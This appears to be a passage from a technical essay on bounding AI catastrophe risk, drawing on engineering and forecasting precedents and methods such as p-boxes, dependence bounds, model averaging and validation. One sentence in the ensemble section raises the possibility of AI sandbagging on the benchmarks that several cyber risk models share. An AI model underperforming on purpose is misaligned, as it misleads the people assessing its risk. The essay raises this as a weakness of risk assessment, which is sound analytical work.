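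The space shuttle's risk could also rise. In 1998 a limited assessment put it at one in 234. A workplace-safety directive required NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. On the first mission after the change, late that year, more debris hit the orbiter, and the recalculated risk went up by about 80%.

Uncrewed rockets provide more data, since 390 of 4,378 launches failed between 1957 and 1999. Benjamin and colleagues compared each rocket's early failure rate with an estimate of the rate from known risks alone. The early failure rate was about ten times that estimate for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. It was about equal to the estimate for Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing.

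Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain why risk assessments poorly predict failures on early flights. Analysts typically model a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. Even if the parts' failure rates and the model's logic are right, the model leaves out faults still present on early flights.

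### Physical constants

Physicists measure the same constants repeatedly, so later values can be used to test earlier error ranges. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, 1986) made this comparison and found that the published uncertainties were consistently too small, both in individual measurements and in the values that experts recommended after reviewing them. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The current value is 299,792, which differs from the 1941 value by about four times the stated error.

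When physicists' stated ranges miss the true value, the usual cause is systematic error. A fault in an instrument or a correction can shift every reading in the same direction, so the readings agree closely but are all wrong. Taking more readings makes the average look more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. The nearest equivalent in a risk model is a wrong dependence assumption, where the analyst treats several estimates as independent evidence even though they share one mistake. Physicists have good theories, plenty of data and colleagues who will repeat the experiment. Experts who estimate the steps of an AI catastrophe have much less of all three, so there is little reason to expect their ranges to be better.

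### Forecasts of AI progress

The record for AI is short. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and nearer-term developments. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

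| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise of this size proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time. But all four surprises were in the same direction, probably because the forecasters expected AI in general to improve more slowly than it did. An analyst who treated the superforecasters' four probabilities as independent steps in a risk model and multiplied them would have given about a one in 32,000 chance to a combination of events that occurred within three years.

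The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

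The tournament also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and the AI experts' was 0.35%, 35 times as high, according to a summary that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so results on the short-term questions don't settle the disagreement.

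Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey of 421 people, many of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They underestimated progress on the fifth, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles used in some of the cyber risk estimates in the previous section. They expected a score of 62%, and the best AI reached 82%.

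The forecasters were less accurate about consequences than about benchmark scores. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high within the year, and it did. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A bound on catastrophe depends more on such consequences than on benchmark scores.

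None of these people had to write down a risk model, so it is hard to say exactly where their reasoning failed. The errors seem to have come from wrong inputs, mainly about the speed of progress and how much AI would help people without expertise. Analysts can correct a wrong input once the evidence is available, but with AI, they may have to set a bound before that evidence exists.

### A biased sample

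These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, and people rarely revisit a risk estimate whose range was about right. The cases therefore can't show how often risk assessments fail. They also include some successes. The 1975 reactor analysts found that a faulty arrangement of check valves was the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of plant, and operators fixed it in the reactors that had it. Delta's early failure rate was largely as expected.

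The reactor range came from log-normal distributions, the Shuttle managers gave a single number, and the tournament forecasters gave probabilities, so none of these was a p-box. There appears to be no systematic study of how often p-boxes in real risk assessments have contained the true value. Such a study would be hard to carry out because the true probability of a rare event cannot be observed. Researchers would need to write p-boxes for many similar systems in advance and then count failures for years.

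Without such a study, the individual errors are a better guide to what p-boxes would have changed. Bounds that allowed for any dependence would have replaced the control-rod figure of 10⁻⁹ with a very wide interval. Wider inputs might have covered the tournament forecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress. But an analyst who left foam strikes out of a Shuttle risk model would have left them out of its p-box too.

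### How far to widen a bound

Benjamin and colleagues turn their data into rough guidelines for new systems. They suggest estimating the known risk and adding a margin for unknown or underrated risks, as a multiple of the known risk:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin ratio)

The ratio of unknown to known risk is zero for a system that has been used at least 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off. It is about 1 for a new system that uses familiar technology and is developed under little time pressure, with safety prioritized over cost. It rises to about 4 for new technology developed under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and can reach 9 in extreme cases. Most people would put frontier AI in one of the last two groups, which means multiplying the known risk by 5 to 10 to get the total.

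In the invented example from the first section, the upper bound was one in 100,000 a year and the limit was one in 10,000. Multiplying the bound by 5 brings it to half the limit, and multiplying it by 10 brings it to the limit, which leaves the AI system no margin.

These multipliers are meant for best estimates, whereas an upper bound already includes some allowance for error. In the reactor study, experience exceeded the central estimate by a factor of 4 to 10 but the upper end by a factor of 2 at most. A careful upper bound may therefore need less widening than the guidelines suggest, though a careless one may need far more. The recalculated risk of the first Shuttle flight was about 80 times the upper end of Wiggins's range.

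We have more reason to doubt that a factor of ten is enough for AI, because current AI risk models cover only a few chosen scenarios, while the reactor and Shuttle analysts tried to cover a whole machine. If those scenarios make up a hundredth of the total risk, a factor of ten still leaves most of it out.

Multiplication also ties the unknown risk to the known one. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that safety improvements often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After the Columbia accident, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections also revealed damage from meteoroids. They accept that the argument fails for narrow fixes. If a developer adds a filter that blocks the one listed pathway nine times out of ten, the bound falls by a factor of ten. The margin for unlisted pathways falls by the same factor, although the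 filter does nothing to block them.

The risks also differ in size. The comparisons with experience involve events with probabilities between about one in 10 and one in 5,000. Supporting a bound of one in 100,000 a year from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 system-years without a catastrophe. When a risk is too small to check against experience, the estimate depends almost entirely on the risk model, as von Hippel warned.

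Multiplying a finished bound by ten is still a useful check. If the result is above the limit, an error no larger than engineers have made before could turn a pass into a failure, so the regulator should not rely on the pass. If the result is below the limit, the regulator still needs evidence that the risk model has the right structure, because the historical multipliers come from machines that analysts understood far better than they understand AI systems.

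## Calculating the risk under several model structures

Multiplying a bound by ten allows for errors of any kind without identifying them. An analyst who can name a doubtful assumption can instead change it and recalculate the risk. Ferson and Siegrist claim that probability bounds analysis can assess "several kinds of model-form uncertainty" this way. They are right about doubts that an analyst can write down as alternatives, such as how events depend on each other, which distribution describes an input, or which equation is correct. The analyst calculates the risk under each alternative and reports a range that contains all the results.

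If ten inputs each have two candidate distributions, testing every combination takes 1,024 runs. Ferson and Siegrist instead enclose each pair of candidates in one p-box and run the calculation once.

### When the steps depend on each other

In the invented example, the upper bound of 10⁻⁵ a year is the product of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. It meets the regulator's limit of 10⁻⁴ only because the analyst treated the three steps as independent. In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out what remains true without any such assumption. If three events have probabilities a, b and c, then:

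max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three happen) ≤ min(a, b, c)

Three events can't happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. In the example, the upper bound becomes 0.01, a thousand times the independent result and a hundred times the limit. The lower bound falls to zero.

The true probability would reach 0.01 only if every year in which the AI system's help got an actor past the bottleneck was also a year in which a capable actor was trying and the defences failed. The condition that an actor is trying is almost true by definition, since an AI system can't help an actor who isn't trying. If the experts took 0.01 to be the chance that such help occurs in a given year, it already includes the chance that somebody tries, and multiplying by 0.05 counts that chance twice. The correct calculation would then be 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is over the limit even if the defences fail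 independently of everything else.

Much weaker dependence is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a capable actor has a 3% chance of getting past the bottleneck instead of 1%, and the defences against anyone who gets past it fail 7% of the time instead of 2%. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.07, or just over 10⁻⁴.

Information about dependence can narrow the range without always lowering the upper bound, which is the one that matters. If the analyst knows only that the steps tend to happen together, the lower bound rises from zero to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the value under independence, but the upper bound stays at 0.01. Analysts need the Fréchet bound only when nobody can supply the conditional probabilities.

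The same problem arises with quantities that vary continuously. Ferson and Siegrist take two quantities, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 25, and ask how likely their sum is to be below 10. If the two are independent, the probability is about 5%. If nothing is known about their dependence, it could be anywhere from 0 to about 33%. Analysts often explore this by varying a correlation coefficient, but that covers only a small part of the possibilities, because many different relationships share the same coefficient. In this example, knowing that the coefficient is zero narrows the range only slightly.

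### Dependent events and correlated errors

Dependence between events is easy to confuse with correlation between uncertain inputs. Events are dependent if one occurring makes another more or less likely, as when a skilled actor is better both at using the AI system and at beating the defences. Inputs are correlated if an analyst who has underestimated one has probably underestimated the other too.

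Jackson and colleagues focus mainly on inputs. They say that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified, because an AI good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The number of possible correlations also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten.

Correlation between inputs strongly affects a simulation that draws each input from a distribution. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 0.05 and the other two probabilities are each equally likely to be at the lower or upper end of their ranges. The average annual risk is 3 × 10⁻⁶ if the two vary independently and 5 × 10⁻⁶ if they are always both low or both high. Neither case can exceed 10⁻⁵, because the interval calculation already set every input to its upper end. That bound therefore holds however errors in the inputs are correlated, but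 it may not hold if the events themselves are dependent, because dependence changes the model's equation.

### A rival equation

Suppose a reviewer rejects the assumption that there is at most one attempt a year. In the reviewer's risk model, AI makes attempts easier to carry out, so between 1 and 20 occur each year. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. This range is the product of the original ranges for the bottleneck and the defences, so the two risk models differ only in how often people try.

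If n attempts each succeed with probability s, independently of each other, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

One attempt at the lowest probability gives an annual risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 20 attempts at the highest give about 4 × 10⁻³. Dependence between attempts can't raise the upper figure above 20 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻³. However, the reviewer assumes that the bottleneck and the defences are independent within each attempt. Without that assumption, a single attempt could succeed with probability 0.01, and the annual upper bound would be 0.2. The effects of changing structural assumptions can multiply, so testing the assumptions one at a time may understate their combined effect.

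### Envelope or average

The analyst now has two ranges, [2 × 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁵] from the original risk model and [2 × 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻³] from the rival model. The Sandia report by Ferson and colleagues reviews ways to combine p-boxes from sources that agree or conflict, and the choice of method makes a large difference here.

The two risk models contradict each other, so at most one of them is right. Reporting only the overlap of their ranges, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, as the region where they agree would leave out the values that made the rival model worrying. The overlap would be correct if both ranges were certain to contain the true risk.

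The envelope is the narrowest range that contains both, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻³. It contains the true risk if either structure and its inputs are right, and the analyst doesn't have to know which structure that is. Its upper end is 40 times the limit.

A weighted average requires a judgement about how likely each structure is to be right. With 90% on the original and 10% on the rival, the upper bound is:

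0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 4 × 10⁻³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is about a tenth of the envelope's upper end but still four times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the rival. If w is the rival's weight, the average meets the limit only when:

(1 − w) × 10⁻⁵ + w × 4 × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁴, so w ≤ 2.3%

To approve the AI system, the regulator must therefore be almost 98% sure that the rival model is wrong. The break-even weight, here 2.3%, is often more useful than the average, because two people who disagree about whether the rival model should get 10% or 40% can still agree that it should get more than 2.3%.

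If the weights are the probabilities that each structure is correct, the average gives the overall probability of catastrophe, which is what the limit restricts. An envelope ignores any knowledge about which structure is more plausible, so one far-fetched candidate can determine its upper end. But an average needs defensible weights. If the analyst can't narrow them at all, the rival's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, and the range of possible averages is the same as the envelope. Even partial agreement on the weights can narrow that range. If the experts agree only that the rival's weight is at most 20%, the upper bound is about 8 × 10⁻⁴.

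A developer can lower either result by choosing which structures to include. Leaving out the rival shrinks the envelope. Adding eight slight variations of the original and weighting all ten risk models equally reduces the rival's weight to 10%, without any new evidence about how often people will try. Weights should therefore go to distinct assumptions, regardless of how many risk models use each one.

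### Weights from data

Bayesian model averaging is a standard way to get weights from evidence. Each candidate model starts with a weight, which the analyst multiplies by the probability that the model gave to what happened. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so models that predicted the data well gain weight at the expense of the others. According to Jackson and colleagues, in weather forecasting this method gives well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

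Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but the absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about which structure is right. If we take the upper end of each range as that structure's prediction and give the rival a starting weight of 10%, the rival's weight is still 9.6% after ten years without a catastrophe. Reducing it to 2.3% would take almost 400 such years.

Data on attempts would distinguish between the risk models sooner. The original model allows at most one attempt a year, so a year with five known attempts would rule it out. Analysts who want informative weights should therefore look for more frequent events to which their risk models assign different probabilities.

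A deeper difficulty arises when none of the candidates is true, because the weights always add up to 1, which assumes that one of them is. Suppose one candidate gives a coin a 40% chance of heads and another gives it 70%, with equal starting weights, while the coin is in fact fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the first candidate has 99.9% of the weight, and the averaged forecast is 40% heads. More data would increase confidence in this forecast without making it more accurate. An envelope from 40% to 70% happens to contain the true value here, but it would fail for a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

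Nobody believes that any existing AI risk model is literally true, so this difficulty applies here. A candidate model could also receive a high weight because it predicts ordinary cybercrime well, yet still be wrong about the rare events the regulator needs to assess.

### Rival projections of sea level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faced a similar choice in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. Researchers had projected the behavior of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets in several ways, and the results differed widely. The IPCC attributed the spread to low agreement about which conceptual models describe ice sheets and which probability distributions represent the main uncertainties.

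*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the IPCC produced four probability distributions for global sea-level rise by 2100. Two were based on large groups of ice-sheet models, the third on a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs can collapse under their own weight, and the fourth on structured expert judgement. The IPCC enclosed the first two in a p-box labelled "medium confidence" and all four in a wider one labelled "low confidence".

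Readers can take a range from such a p-box, from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile. Every distribution inside the p-box gives at least a 66% chance that the true value falls in that range. With very high emissions, the medium-confidence range is 0.6 to 1.0 metres and the low-confidence range is 0.6 to 1.6 metres. The IPCC called the first range "likely" but did not assign a likelihood to the second.

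*Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues, 2024) combines the same four distributions into one. The combined distribution follows the average of the two medium-confidence distributions in the middle and moves towards the outer edges of the wide p-box in the tails. The two approaches give very different answers on whether seas will rise by more than a metre by 2100.

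| Emissions | Range across the four distributions | Single combined distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% to 7% | 4% |
| Very high | 2% to 51% | 16% |

A single figure of 16% is easier for a coastal planner to use than a range from 2% to 51%, and Grandey and colleagues argue that such a wide range can hinder decisions. They also warn that users may mistake the edges of a p-box for a precise forecast. But the 16% depends on their judgement about which distributions to trust in the middle and in the tails, and they expect a panel of experts might struggle to agree on this. They recommend publishing the p-box or the separate projections alongside the combined figure, so that users can see how much the methods' results differ.

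Averaging can produce an answer that no method supports. For 2300, with very high emissions, projections that allow ice cliffs to collapse give a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, and the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3. The average of the two midpoints is about 8.4 metres, which is in neither range.

Readers can overlook a structural doubt that appears only in the text, as happened with earlier IPCC reports. The 2007 report left rapid changes in ice flow out of its projections of total sea-level rise and warned that larger rises were possible. The 2013 report gave a likely range with a caveat that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one cited the caveat as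 the reason. All five also misread the likely range, most of them treating a probability of about 66% as 90%. In 2021 the IPCC therefore put the low-confidence numbers in the same tables and figures as the others.

AI risk analysts could copy the two labelled p-boxes fairly easily. In the invented example, the table would list the original risk model and its rival, each with a note on how much evidence supports it. But even with observations of ice sheets and several groups of working models, the IPCC assigned a likelihood only to the middle of the distribution, and a limit on catastrophe risk concerns events thousands of times rarer.

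### Several risk models for AI

The experts at the workshop on AI risk modelling largely agreed that the field should expect to need many risk models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that different decisions call for different model structures. A regulator checking whether risk exceeds a limit needs clarity near that limit, while a developer choosing between safeguards needs an accurate picture of how each one works. The second is that comparing a set of risk models with different assumptions, called an ensemble, shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging the results and cite Bayesian model averaging as a precedent, but they say how to combine the outputs is still an open question.

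They also argue that risk models with different numbers can still be useful together if they give the same ranking of the available safeguards. The invented example partly supports this. Halving the chance that defences fail halves the upper bound in both structures. But cutting the number of attempts from 20 to 5 reduces the upper bound by three quarters in the rival structure and not at all in the original, which allows at most one attempt. The two structures therefore rank these safeguards differently. Even if the rankings matched, the regulator still wouldn't know whether the AI system met the limit.

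Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when risk models built on different assumptions give similar answers, but that depends on how different the assumptions are. The nine cyber risk models share two benchmarks, so sandbagging on those benchmarks could make all nine estimates too low. In that case, their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. A better ensemble would include at least one risk model that doesn't rely on benchmark scores and at least one built by people who expect the risk to be high.

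Each new structure needs its own estimates from experts, and workshop participants thought that AI risk modelling was already short of resources. Results from different structures can also be hard to compare. A first step that needs few resources is to change one assumption at a time in an existing risk model, as the reviewer did with the number of attempts.

### Every structure that fits the known facts

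An ensemble contains only the model structures that somebody has built. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) instead consider every combination of an equation and a probability distribution consistent with what the analyst knows, then find the highest and lowest probability of failure among them. If the analyst's information is correct, the true probability must lie between these two values, and narrowing the range would require new information.

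Their simplest example is a puzzle about a seesaw. Suppose the average of some quantity is m and it can't be negative. How often could it be at least a, where a is larger than m? Think of probability as a lump of modelling clay spread along a plank that must balance at m. To get as much clay as possible at or beyond a, put that clay exactly at a, where it has the least leverage, and put the rest at zero. The plank balances when the share at a is m/a, so:

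P(quantity ≥ a) ≤ m/a

This result, known as Markov's inequality, can be used to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from the cyber risk models, which give only an expected loss. If the expected loss is $1 billion a year, the annual chance of losing $1 trillion or more is at most one in 1,000, whatever the structure of the risk. But a limit of one in 10,000 would require an expected loss of no more than $100 million a year, including losses from all ordinary attacks. The estimate of expected loss would also have to include rare, extreme losses.

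A physical example shows how much a bound can suffer when the equation is in doubt. At the California Institute of Technology, researchers fired small steel balls at steel plates. Owhadi and colleagues wanted an upper bound on the chance that a ball would fail to pierce the plate. They supposed that the equation for the size of the hole was unknown, but that its average area was at least 5.5 square millimetres and that changes in the plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the ball's speed could alter the area by at most 8.86, 4.17 and 7.20 square millimetres respectively. The three factors varied independently. A standard inequality then gives:

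exp(−2 × 5.5² / (8.86² + 4.17² + 7.20²)) = 66.4%

The best possible bound may be lower, but 66.4% is valid for every equation consistent with those facts. They also found that when the equation is only loosely known, uncertainty about some of the inputs may have no effect on the bound, in which case collecting better data on them would be a waste of effort.

The Fréchet bound is a simple case of the same method. The known facts are the three upper probabilities and the requirement that all three steps occur, and the highest probability of catastrophe consistent with them is 0.01. If the analyst isn't sure that a catastrophe needs all three steps, the best possible upper bound is 1. For AI, the method mainly shows which facts analysts would have to establish to justify a low bound.

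### Risk models close to the chosen one

A further approach keeps the chosen risk model as a reference and asks how bad things could be in any other risk model that is close to it. Researchers usually measure closeness by relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the reference and Q is the alternative, it is:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

The sum runs over every possible outcome x. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they diverge. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so it isn't a true distance. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) describes bounds that hold for every alternative distribution whose divergence is within a chosen maximum, assuming the true distribution is one of them.

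For a single event with probability p in the reference, the worst case is the largest q that satisfies:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ maximum distance

With p at 10⁻⁵ and a maximum distance of 0.001, q can be as high as 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 38 times the original bound. That distance is small, equal to the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 52.2% of the time. Even a thousand tosses would often be too few to distinguish the two.

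| Maximum distance from the reference | Coin at that distance from a fair one | Highest probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00014 | 50.8% heads | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 52.2% heads | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 57% heads | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 72% heads | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The AI system therefore meets the limit only if the chosen risk model is within 0.00014 of the truth. Estimates of rare events are this sensitive because changing a tiny probability hardly alters the overall distribution. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that the upper bound rises to 1 once the distance reaches −ln p, which is about 11.5 here.

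Other measures can give tighter results. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) compares bounds from relative entropy with bounds from Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes relative entropy as a special case. The relative-entropy bounds are tighter for common events, and the Rényi bounds are tighter for sufficiently rare ones. Both take little computation, so an analyst can calculate both and use the lower. But the tighter bounds require more knowledge about how the reference and the truth can differ. In the extreme case, an analyst who knows that no true probability is more than five times its value in the reference can cap the risk at 5 × 10⁻⁵. To justify that factor of five for a catastrophe, the analyst would already need to know most of what the calculation is meant to find out.

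The maximum distance raises the same problem. In fields with plenty of historical data, analysts can estimate how far their reference might be from the truth. For an AI catastrophe, they would have to choose the distance themselves, and choosing 0.001 for a single event amounts to choosing 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

Relative entropy also can't cover outcomes that the reference treats as impossible. The definition in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) requires any event with zero probability in the reference to have zero probability in the alternative too. If the reference lists each route to catastrophe separately and gives one of them zero probability, that route stays excluded however large the maximum distance is.

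### Which method to use

The methods give very different upper bounds for the invented example, and they ask the analyst to defend different things.

| Method | Upper bound | What the analyst has to defend, besides the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original risk model | 10⁻⁵ | One attempt a year at most, three necessary steps, independence |
| Any dependence between steps | 10⁻² | One attempt a year at most, three necessary steps |
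| Envelope with the rival | 4 × 10⁻³ | One of the two structures is right |
| 90/10 average | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | One of the two structures is right, and the weights |
| Relative entropy, distance 0.001 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | The truth is within that distance |

The AI system passes only with the original risk model. A regulator who saw this table would have good reason to withhold approval until there was evidence about how often people try and whether the steps are independent.

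Dependence is the best place to start, because the calculation takes a minute and experts can often replace the bound with conditional probabilities. When informed people disagree about the structure, the analyst should calculate the risk under each one and report the envelope for comparison with the limit. An average is suitable as a best estimate, or for comparing safeguards, if the weights have some support. If they have none, the break-even weight is more useful to the regulator. Optimal uncertainty quantification suits problems with a few well-established facts. At present, parts of an AI system's defences fit that description better than a whole route to catastrophe does. Relative entropy works best as a stress test, in which the analyst reports the distance at which the bound crosses the limit and the reader judges whether the risk model could be that accurate.

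An envelope or an average can't include a structure that nobody has proposed, and fixed weights don't describe an attacker who compares the available routes and takes the easiest. In both cases the true risk may exceed the highest bound in the table.

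## Measuring a risk model's error against data

Calculating the risk under several model structures shows how much the results differ, but all of them could be wrong in the same direction. Engineers measure a calculation's error by comparing it with measurements from the real world, which they call validation. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) add this error to the width of the p-box. This gives decision-makers a single range that allows for uncertainty about the equations as well as the inputs.

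Engineers often need an answer for conditions they can't test. Aircraft designers, for example, have data from wind tunnels but want to know what will happen in flight. A calculation's validation domain is the set of conditions under which it has been compared with data, and its application domain is the set of conditions for which engineers want an answer. When the two domains differ, engineers have to estimate how the calculation's error changes between them.

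### From test error to a wider bound

Roy and Oberkampf's method has five main steps:

1. Calculate a p-box for the conditions of interest, using only the uncertainty in the inputs.
2. Make the same calculation for each available test, and measure how far the results are from the prediction.
3. Fit a line to those errors to see how they change with the test conditions.
4. Extend the line to the conditions of interest and add a margin, because a line through a few points may be wrong.
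5. Move the left-hand curve of the p-box further left by that total, and the right-hand curve further right.

For the second step they use the area validation metric:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

Here F is the predicted cumulative distribution and S is the observed one, a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of n measurements. The area between the two curves has the same units as the measured quantity. If a simulation predicts the right spread of temperatures but is always 3 degrees too hot, the curves are 3 degrees apart at every height and the area between them is 3 degrees. An analyst can calculate this area from a handful of measurements.

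When the prediction is a p-box, only the part of the observed curve outside the box counts toward the error, so a single measurement anywhere inside gives an error of zero. Roy and Oberkampf think this leeway is appropriate when a test provides too little information for a sharp prediction. But it can mislead an analyst if a test with poorly recorded inputs produces a wide p-box and no measured error, and the analyst then applies that zero to a case with a much narrower p-box.

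### A wind tunnel that may get too cold

The worked example is a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it speeds up, and below 80 K (−193 °C) it can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage whatever is in the tunnel. The operators want 95% confidence that the temperature will be at least 80 K. One run of the simulation gives 85.3 K.

Two inputs are uncertain. The temperature of the supply air varies randomly around 1,200 K, with a standard deviation of 40 K. The effective radius of the tunnel is between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, depending on whether the layer of air along the walls is smooth or turbulent, which nobody has measured. Roy and Oberkampf take ten radii from that interval and draw 100 supply temperatures for each. Each radius gives one cumulative curve, and the outer edges of the ten curves form the p-box. Counting only the uncertainty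 in these two inputs, the chance of falling below 80 K is at most about 3%.

The tunnel will run at a pressure of 20 megapascals, but the tests stop at 12. The area metric is 3.1 K at 7 megapascals, 2.89 K at 10 and 2.8 K at 12. Ten measurements at 10 megapascals average 82.4 K, about 3 K below the prediction. Roy and Oberkampf made these synthetic test data by adding an assumed bias and random error to the output of their own simulation, so the example shows how the method works but not whether it gives the right answer for a real tunnel.

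A straight line through the three errors slopes gently downwards and reaches 2.30 K at 20 megapascals. The margin for extending it that far is:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 12.71 × 0.02433 × 3.125 ≈ 0.97 K

Here n is the number of tests, x is the target pressure, x̄ is the average test pressure and s measures how much the errors scatter around the line. The multiplier t, for 95% confidence, is so large because a line has two adjustable numbers, which leaves only one of the three tests for estimating the scatter. With ten tests, t would be 2.31. The square root grows as the target pressure moves away from the average test pressure.

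The estimated error at 20 megapascals is therefore 2.30 + 0.97 = 3.27 K. Roy and Oberkampf add 0.86 K for numerical error, because the simulation divides the tunnel into a limited number of cells. They then move both edges of the p-box outwards by the total, 4.13 K. This puts the probability that the temperature falls below 80 K between 0 and 0.25, and they conclude that the operators should start with hotter air. A direct calculation from the published inputs gives an upper bound of about 0.34 instead of 0.25. The difference may come from using only 100 samples for each curve.

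Most of that upper probability comes from error in the equations, which would not show up in an analysis of the inputs alone. Roy and Oberkampf report that, in limited testing, model-form uncertainty has been a dominant part of the total uncertainty, even for relatively accurate simulations.

The result still depends on the error following a straight line beyond the tests. In the tests, the air along the walls flowed smoothly, but at 20 megapascals it may be turbulent. The example allows for that change through the range of radii. If nobody had known about turbulence, the three test errors would not have revealed it.

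*Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) applies a modified version of the metric to a problem closer to catastrophe risk. In the challenge, a company had 450 storage tanks, one of which had failed a safety check, and wanted to know whether the others might break. The data came from only six tanks, and nobody had measured the stress in the tank walls directly. Choudhary and colleagues estimated a probability of failure as high as 0.0034 and judged the tanks unsafe. They accept that their approach gives wider ranges than usual, sometimes much wider, but argue that this is right when the main problem is lack of knowledge.

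### Correcting the prediction

Instead of only widening a prediction, an analyst can estimate its error and correct for it. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), did this by adding a term for the difference between the equations and reality, now usually known as the model discrepancy. (O'Hagan is the statistician who called the bounds in probability bounds analysis arbitrary.) Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, write the approach as:

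measurement = m(θ, x) + δ(x) + ε

The first term is the computer model's prediction under conditions x, with adjustable parameters θ. The discrepancy δ(x) is the model's systematic error under those conditions, and ε is random measurement error. Since δ is unknown, Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as a random smooth curve, called a Gaussian process. This assumes that systematic errors are similar under similar conditions and nearly unrelated under very different ones.

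Without a discrepancy term, the fitted parameters absorb the model's error. In one experiment, *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simple model of blood flow to data generated by a more complex one. The more the two models differed, the more biased the simple model's estimate of resistance became. With a discrepancy term, the estimated ranges covered the true values. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), a review, recommends adding the term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern, or when the equations leave out important effects.

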